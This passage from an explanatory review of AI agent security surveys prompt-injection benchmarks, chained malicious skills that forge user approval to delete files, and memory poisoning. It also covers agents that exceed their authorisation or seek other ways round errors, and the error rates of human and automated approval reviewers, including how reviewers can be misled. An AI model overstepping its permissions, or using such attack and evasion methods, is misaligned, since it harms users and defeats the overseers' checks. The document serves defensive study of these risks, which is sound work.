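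The text that comes with a connector can change too, and it affects when the agent uses each tool. After ChatGPT introduced a field that lets connectors add their own instructions to the model's context, 283 connectors began using it in a little under two months. Most use it to help the agent work with the connector. The Aleph connector tells agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result, and PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to call a second AI service, so data may travel further than the user expects.

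Approvals also go out of date even when the connector stays the same. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title phrase for access that an agent keeps after the step that required it. For example, a coding agent may need to edit a second file to finish a change, but a fixed allow rule lets it keep editing that file for the rest of the run. Help Net Security notes that an employee may also move to another department while her agent keeps its old access.

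### Access compared with need

Broad access is excessive only if the task does not need it, and companies granted far too much of it before they had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a security vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. According to the paper, excess access persists because people who have it mostly never use it. Agents may be less predictable in how they use it. An employee will usually ignore a database she has no reason to open, but an agent that runs into an error may look for another way in, as some of Anthropic's did.

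Laboratory studies suggest that agents often take more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* describes a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the FORTIS benchmark also found substantial over-privilege in ten leading models. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes a test in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, which suggests that operators should limit access even if no attacker can reach the agent.

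One remedy would be to let the model work out which permissions a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each task, a model wrote a policy stating which files the agent could read, change or run. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions, and automated tests showed whether the task and an attack would succeed under the model's policy.

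The models made errors in both directions. They often left out permissions that the task required while granting access that it never used, including access to sensitive files. A model that was simply too generous could become safer by granting less, but these models would then have failed at even more tasks. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error without correcting it. (*Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses the name AuthBench for a different benchmark, which tests whether an authorisation system blocks calls that depart from the user's task.)

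A developer can also test whether a task needs a permission by removing it and checking whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Its system runs a task with all the permissions a file requests, then repeats it with one removed. If the result passes the same tests both times, the task did not need that permission. The system flagged all 314 malicious files in the trial and 3 of the 85 harmless ones, so harmless files in this sample rarely requested permissions that the tested task did not need. The result depends on the task, since a permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing a release.

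A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions to compare an agent's access with. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found more than one smallest set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks using Google's services. The competing sets always allowed different operations. For example, an agent looking for a colleague's address might be able to find it in either the user's contacts or her calendar. Neither permission is narrower, so an administrator has to choose which data to expose.

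## Laboratory tests of multi-step attacks

Researchers use simulated workplaces to measure how often an attack on an agent would work, because settings files and connector records show only what an attacker could reach through the agent. In a simulation, researchers can plant hostile text and count the successful attacks without harming anyone.

### How a hijacking test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with email and calendars, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools that change its made-up data.

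Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising the appointments on a given day. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address, and the researchers plant it in something the agent will read while working. Once the agent stops, one small program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task is done, and another checks whether the attacker's is.

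AgentDojo pairs each user task with each injection task (an attacker's goal) in the same environment. The office environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The four environments together have 97 user tasks and 629 cases but only 27 injection tasks, so one unusually easy injection task can noticeably raise the overall attack success rate.

The researchers used fixed programs as checkers because planted text that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. They scored the user's task as well as the attacker's because an agent that refused to do anything would be secure but useless. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), *AgentDojo* also includes runs in which the user directly asks for the attacker's task. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to complete it under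 attack doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task. One attacker goal in the travel agency required two unrelated actions, booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details. Attacks with this goal never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often completed only one of the two actions. In the Slack workplace, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read, 92% of attacks on the same model succeeded.

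### Single messages and longer attacks

Some later models almost completely resist AgentDojo's main attack, a single planted message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this attack on six models with one spread over up to five planted messages. In the longer version, the early messages give the agent a plausible reason for an intermediate step, such as searching the inbox, so that the harmful action looks like a natural continuation.

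| Model | Single message | Several messages | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The percentages fit a sample of 144 cases per model, which would mean that GPT-5.1's failures rose from 3 to 31. Gemini's failure rate barely changed and Claude resisted both versions, so spreading out an attack doesn't help against every model.

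The two attacks also differed in more than the number of messages, because another model wrote the longer attack and revised it in response to what the agent did, while the single message had fixed wording. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of message count and revision on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Allowing more messages raised the success rate steeply, to about 80% for GPT-4o at five messages, while allowing more rounds of revision raised it gradually. The number of messages therefore seems to matter more than revision, at least for those two older models.

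AgentLAB has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments and covers five types of attack. In two of them the attacker is the user, so they provide little evidence about attacks through text from strangers. The other three use planted content. One is the injected tasks described above. Another gradually shifts the agent's goal, for example from finding the cheapest product to favouring a brand, and succeeded in 73.7% of cases against GPT-5.1 and 5.3% against Claude. In the third, the agent saves planted text in its long-term memory as if it were the user's preference, and acts on it later. Claude resisted every injected task, but this memory attack succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases, so a model's score on one type of attack is a poor predictor of its score on another.

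Extra steps can also make an attack less likely to succeed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used 20 scenarios to vary how far into a task the agent met the planted text. The odds it reports correspond to 12 successes when the text came first, 4 when it came second, 2 when it came third and none after that. This is partly because an agent stops reading once it has finished its task, so it may not reach text planted later.

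### Chained skills

A skill is an installable package of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a report. An agent loads a skill when it seems relevant and may use several in one job. People share skills through public repositories, where attackers can publish them too.

*Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) tested malicious skills designed to work together. An early skill has the agent write a progress note that combines a true statement about the agent's work with a false claim that the user has approved some further action. A later skill tells the agent to act on the note. In one example, the user asks for a summary of some files and wants the originals preserved. The agent writes the summary, records that a source file is approved for cleanup, and then deletes the file.

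The researchers tested four kinds of harm: sending task material outside, running an outside program, deleting a file, and writing false content into the result. They tried 115 pairings of a task with a harm on each of six models, and the chains produced the selected harm in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%). Every model carried out each kind of harm in more than half of its attempts. GPT-5.4's score on the user's own task changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points, so a user who checked just the requested work might have noticed nothing.

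They also compared the full chain with three altered versions, using 115 attempts per version on each of two models:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Full chain, but the note says the action is unauthorised | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All the instructions merged into one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| One skill that openly states the harmful goal | 3.5% | 3.5% |

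This is the strongest evidence here that dividing an attack into steps can make it more effective. It doesn't show which part of the division matters, because merging the skills also removed the written note. Dong and colleagues had also tuned the full chain through trial runs, which may have put the merged version at a disadvantage. Longer chains didn't always do better. When the researchers added a fifth skill with no function to the four that falsified results, success on GPT-5.4 fell from 90.3% to 45.2%.

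Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can learn from such a note. Let FA be the chance that the agent wrongly allows an action the user prohibited, and FD the chance that it wrongly denies one the user permitted. If it decides from the note and its immediate context alone, then

FA + FD ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently this information is distributed in the two situations, from 0 if there is no difference to 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. If there is no difference and the agent acts on 80% of the notes, it will allow 80% of the prohibited actions and deny 20% of the permitted ones. A stricter agent would allow fewer prohibited actions but deny more permitted ones. The agent can avoid this limit by checking the user's original request, and a reviewer that reads the user's messages, as Claude Code's does, at least has the right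 information.

The 74.2% figure applies only once the malicious skills are available to the agent, usually as a set of four or five. Dong and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the topic of the user's request and the files involved, and could practise on a copy. Few attackers will know that much about a stranger's work, although someone who publishes skills for a common task could guess much of it.

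### Varying access and approval

According to the structural argument, hostile input, broad access and automatic approval together cause more harm than the sum of their separate effects. A direct test would keep the model, tasks and attack the same while switching each condition on and off, which gives eight combinations. Such experiments are hard to find, and the closest ones change one condition at a time.

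*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a test that withholds tools from an agent at each step of a task. If the agent lacks a tool when it reads an attacker's planted text, the text cannot make the agent call that tool, however persuasive the wording. That much is true without an experiment, but an experiment is needed to measure how many attacks can still succeed with the remaining tools.

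Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read anything untrusted, and then removed the rest. Attacks then succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for similar attacks on the same model with every tool available. But in 17% of the test cases, as in the triage example, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

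In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) directly tested how the number of connectors affects attack success. They connected agents to between one and five MCP servers, one of them hostile. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server and 78.3% with five. This increase is consistent with the structural argument, but the evidence is weak because the models date from 2024 and the paper doesn't report the number of cases for each server count.

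*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several approval arrangements on 682 software tasks. In 275 of the tasks the danger came from planted instructions, and in the others from an agent's mistake or a risky request. With no approval, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. Four automated checks that read the text of requests and commands reduced this to between 15.0% and 18.8%. With a fifth, Claude Code's auto mode running on other companies' models, the rate was 14.8%, but in a different harness.

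These gains are small, and the smallest, about six tasks, could be due to chance because each task ran only once per arrangement. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With no approval, replacing the agent's model with DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the harm rate from 19.7% to 52.7%.

Broad access can affect behaviour even without an attacker. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test that gives an agent six tools. The standard ones return a temporary error on the first call and work on the second, while the riskier ones work immediately. An agent without the riskier tools would have to try again. In a test of the same kind, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* found that a model took more privilege than it needed 45.2% of the time. Prompting the model to show restraint lowered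 this only to 41.2%.

All these experiments measure how often something goes wrong, not how much damage it does. This makes them limited tests of the structural argument, because broad access mainly increases the damage from each successful attack. An attack that succeeds equally often against a test database and a live one gets the same score on both.

### Adapting and trying again

A fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against others. In their tests, small changes in an attack's wording made a large difference. Addressing GPT-4o by the wrong name cut attack success from 45.8% to 23.7%, while choosing the best of four phrasings for each task raised it by about 10%.

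GPT-5.1's results may be an example of the problem. AgentDojo's attack had been public since 2024, so training could have taught newer models to recognise that message without making them resistant to attacks in general. GPT-5.1 failed ten times as often against the longer attack, which a model wrote and revised during the test. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the longer attack differed in other ways too. Researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences got past all of them, which is stronger evidence of the problem.

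Newer tests are designed to be harder to memorize. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo with hostile text arriving by two routes, to see whether conclusions about one held for the other. AgentDyn, a 2026 test described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass it simply by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

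Even an attacker who never adapts can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a success rate that looks negligible in a table may be enough for an attacker to succeed.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which a benchmark average doesn't establish. If GPT-5.1's 2.08% means that every case has that chance on every attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 88% of the time. But if 3 of the 144 cases always work and the others never do, repeating an attack gains nothing. Running each case once can't distinguish these possibilities, but running each one 100 times would.

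Claude's score of zero is still compatible with a failure rate that a persistent attacker could exploit. A model that fails 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 144 independent cases without a failure.

### What simulations leave out

Laboratory tests can also overstate the risk. AgentDojo places hostile text where the agent will need to read it, whereas a real attacker may not know which emails or files the agent will open. AgentDojo also runs tool calls without asking anyone, so it can count attacks that a person would have stopped at an approval prompt. A simulated bank makes any transfer that its tools allow, while a real one may have spending limits and fraud checks. In the skills study, a recording service inside the test environment captured outgoing data, so a "success" means the agent tried to send the data, not that anyone received it.

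A simulation may also omit weaknesses present in working software. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and combined separate flaws into complete attacks on five of them, without user approval. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenClaw failure that involved no attacker. A user asked for a basic security check, and a series of tool calls that each seemed justified led to firewall changes and a service restart that made the system inaccessible.

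## Trials of human and automated approval

A person who understood what the firewall change would do could have stopped OpenClaw from making its own system inaccessible. But approval helps only if the reviewer notices the dangerous action among the ordinary ones. In 2026 Anthropic tested how often people notice, and compared them with Claude Code's automated reviewer.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

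Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful.

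The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

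Having a person check every command that the reviewer model allowed would have raised the number blocked in this trial only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the model caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the model missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, so the two checks did not fail independently.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say in its article how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous prompt. The drop is good evidence that repeated prompts wear people down if the timing was random. Otherwise, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

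The miss rates, 86% for the testers and 11% for the reviewer, happen to be close to those of the weak and strong gates in the earlier calculation. Replacing the testers with the reviewer would cut the number of harmful actions about eightfold, and a narrower token would have to cut it by more than that to be more effective.

### What carries over to ordinary work

With 1,053 testers, the human figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear whether developers at work behave like these testers.

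The testers had no code or accounts of their own at risk. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a study environment could matter much, whereas the maintainer in the triage example has a repository to lose. This would make the 13.6% too low for real work. Other features of the trial would make it too high, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and because the command was clearly dangerous, while a competent attacker would try to make it look routine. How well the testers could judge a command is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its article but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

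Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. If the dangerous commands came from categories that the reviewer's rules already name, the test was easier for the reviewer than less familiar dangers would be. The trial also did not measure false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% score means little without a figure for how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions.

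People did much better in an independent trial under different conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

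The artificial setting alone cannot explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little, because nothing real was at stake in Yan's trial either. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and answered only 18 prompts. They also saw an action worth refusing more than a third of the time, which would keep most people alert. A developer may answer hundreds of prompts without seeing one. The rate at which people catch dangerous actions therefore varies, probably with how many prompts they see, how clear the prompts are and how often refusing is the right answer.

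For a second group of Yan's participants, a model approved some actions itself and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions and three that the task required, and participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of referring them, it would have prevented all the overreach, but the agent would have failed to do 3 of the 11 things the user wanted.

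A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until a prompt appeared. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions shown to them, a higher share than either of the other groups. Yan warns that this is not a clean comparison, because the rules determined which prompts each person saw.

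### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who answer many prompts to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of this than the high approval rate among Claude Code users, which doesn't establish that their attention has dropped.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left fewer detailed comments. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. The agents' changes did not get smaller over time, and in the same repositories the approval rate for changes written by people fell. Reviewing code is a longer and more deliberate task than answering a permission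 prompt, so fatigue with prompts may well be worse.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had enabled automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes it.

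*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that more transparency does not always make oversight easier, so adding information to each prompt may not solve the problem. The study suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, a smaller and more useful addition than a full explanation. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving. A harness that learns from a user's clicks could therefore treat fatigue as a preference and create a permanent allow rule.

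If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking them to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, not with a human experiment, but figures from Anthropic's trial can illustrate it. Suppose one harness asks the user to approve every action, and a dangerous command arrives after the fiftieth prompt, when the user catches 5% of such commands. A second harness uses a filter to approve most actions automatically, so the user is still fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous commands the filter refers to them. Even if the filter wrongly approved 70% of dangerous commands, the user would catch about as many as before (0.30 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05). Neither harness is good, since both let through about 95% of dangerous commands, but the second interrupts the user far less.

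### How the automated reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. When a tool returns a web page, a file or other content, a separate detector scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the detector finds something suspicious, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning that the agent should distrust the content and return to the user's request.

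The classifier checks actions before they run and, according to Anthropic, works in two stages. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This keeps costs down because most actions pass the first stage and skip the second.

The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, including rules against irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security settings, and bypassing review of shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. It is meant to interpret authorisation strictly, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction. By default, it treats only the code repository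 in which the agent is working as trusted.

The classifier bases this judgement on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results and also the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier by claiming that the user has already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

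When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After repeated blocks, control returns to the user, or the run ends if it is a script with no user present. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also now checks whether the destination of a code change is public or private, which would help against leaks like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub.

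Codex's Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions, because it considers only connector calls that need approval and requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI reports that the reviewer rarely runs its own checks. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

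### Error rates published by the vendors

An automated reviewer can fail by blocking a harmless action or by allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic published rates for both kinds of error in March 2026, and Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's rates in April.

| Reviewer | What the test counted | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents that it blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 |
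| Claude Code | Real overreaching actions that it missed | 17% | 52 |
| Claude Code | Synthetic data thefts that it missed | 5.7% | 1,000 |
| Codex | Requests that users had approved but it denied | 0.9% | Size not given |
| Codex | Synthetic overreaching actions that it missed | 9.7% | Size not given |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections that it missed, in three categories of attack | 0.7% | Size not given |

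The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents, because those actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least precise. It represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

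In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

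The two-stage design also contributes to the misses. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and 1.8% of the thefts, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower stage allowed about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the filter had blocked, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. An organisation with more to lose might prefer to use the fast filter alone and accept the interruptions, though its staff might then turn the reviewer off.

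Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 10 in 100,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them and about 400 harmless ones. A person reviewing all these blocks would soon learn to dismiss them. Auto mode avoids this by returning each block to the agent, which usually finds another way. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But many of those blocks could be false alarms, because the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

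Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had worked and kept another secret for the retest. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is probably slightly too low for unseen attacks, because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making its changes. If the earlier miss rate on the secret set was also 12%, the new one would be nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

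OpenAI mainly reports how seldom its automated reviewer interrupts people. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests would have gone to a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer reduced interruptions overall by a factor of roughly 200.

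OpenAI measured the reviewer's 99% approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so the rate does not show whether the reviewer's approvals were correct. The same post lists fatigue and lack of expertise among the reasons users approve things they don't understand. The reviewer may therefore have been right to refuse some of the 0.9% it rejected. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When destructive deletion and tampering are included, the miss rate rises to 9.8%. OpenAI says this is mostly because the additional cases were not serious enough to block.

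The rates cannot be used to tell which company's reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases of overreach while Anthropic used real ones. Codex's reviewer also checks only actions that the sandbox would have stopped.

### Ambiguous requests and unneeded actions

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on cases chosen to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 server administration requests that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target or the acceptable risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation. More than a third of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. The agent often used such edits to do what it would otherwise have done with a command.

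The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the others, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different tasks rather than to an error by the company. They also ran their test before Anthropic made its improvements with Apollo. Even so, vague requests are common, and a reviewer that most often errs by misjudging consent will probably struggle with them.

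In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether permission systems would allow calls that an agent's task did not need, such as changing the wrong standing payment. They had the agent propose such calls in the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and weighted each call by the harm it could do, so an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total. Four research systems using the same underlying model allowed 8% to 11%, and a list of permitted tool names with no limits on their arguments would have allowed 36%.

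Auto mode interfered little with legitimate work, reducing completed tasks from 92.4% to 89.0%. One of the research systems reduced completion by 35 percentage points, but another, Progent, did not reduce it at all and still allowed only 10%, so a stricter gate need not make an agent less useful. Auto mode's score partly reflects its purpose, because Anthropic built it to stop destructive or outward-facing actions, not every unnecessary action. More worryingly, it would have allowed the calls needed for 74 of the 581 planted attacks it faced (13%). In those cases, protection depends on the model ignoring the planted text and never making the calls, so 13% is not the attacks' success rate.

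### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned the outside firm Trajectory Labs to measure how often indirect prompt injection succeeds against complete products, with the model and its reviewer working together. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026.

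| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude's latest models | Bypass mode, no reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Full access, no reviewer | 19.03% |

These percentages correspond to 42 successes in 720 attempts for Codex with its reviewer and 137 without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three Claude models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models ignored nearly every attack by themselves, so their reviewer had almost none left to stop. The zero is therefore very weak evidence that the reviewer works, although it is good evidence that the models resist these attacks. OpenAI's reviewer faced many more attacks that had worked on the agent, and it appears to have stopped about two thirds of them.

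The comparison between the companies also needs caution. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools and did not test the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying models rather than of all the protections a user would have. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose results it did not report. Attacks might transfer more easily to a related model, which would favour OpenAI, or newer Claude models might have learned to resist attacks that worked on their predecessor. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

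None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were repeats of only 72 scenarios, so the result is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being able to succeed. If the attempts had been independent, the result would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a working multi-step attack on Claude Code's reviewer that August. This is compatible with the perfect score in Trajectory Labs' tests, because Trajectory Labs fixed its scenarios in advance, while a researcher working against a live product can adapt to what the reviewer blocks. Rehberger may also have used a kind of attack that the tests never included, in which case the score is no evidence about it.

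### Relying on an automated reviewer

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, since people who click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely. But he notes that a reviewer that catches 89% still misses 11%, and he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. After Rehberger's attack, Willison agreed with him that anyone who might attract an attacker should run unattended agents in a sandbox.

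Vendors claim less than the headline figures suggest. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such reviewers ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

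Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every action. The 1,053-person trial suggests that few people do so for long. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is most likely to work if the automated reviewer handles routine requests, so that the user sees only a few prompts and has a reason to read each one.

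## Whether an approval covers everything that then runs

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt describes what will happen. Many commands start other programs, so a prompt that shows only the command can be accurate and still leave out most of what runs.

For example, a software package can include scripts that the package manager (the program that downloads and installs packages) runs automatically during installation, and these scripts can write files and contact the network. The attack on Cline probably began when its triage agent ran an installation command. An approval prompt would have shown that command accurately, but a maintainer who approved it would not have known what the installation would run.

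The same thing happens without an attacker. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval record identified the exact command and listed one effect, that a process would run. The installation also started a script that sets up Git hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at moments such as a commit. It wrote a file in the project folder too, although the record listed no file changes.

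### When an approval is complete

Zhang and colleagues define a condition that an approval must meet to cover everything that follows. An approval is complete (they say "closure-bound") when the effects of every possible execution are contained in the effects that the record names. In symbols:

Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p) for every τ in C

C is the set of all executions that the approved command could lead to, given the project's files and the computer's initial state. Eff(τ) is the set of effects of one execution τ, and Rep(p) is the set of effects named in the approval record p. The researchers sort effects into six kinds: running a process, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container and using an MCP tool.

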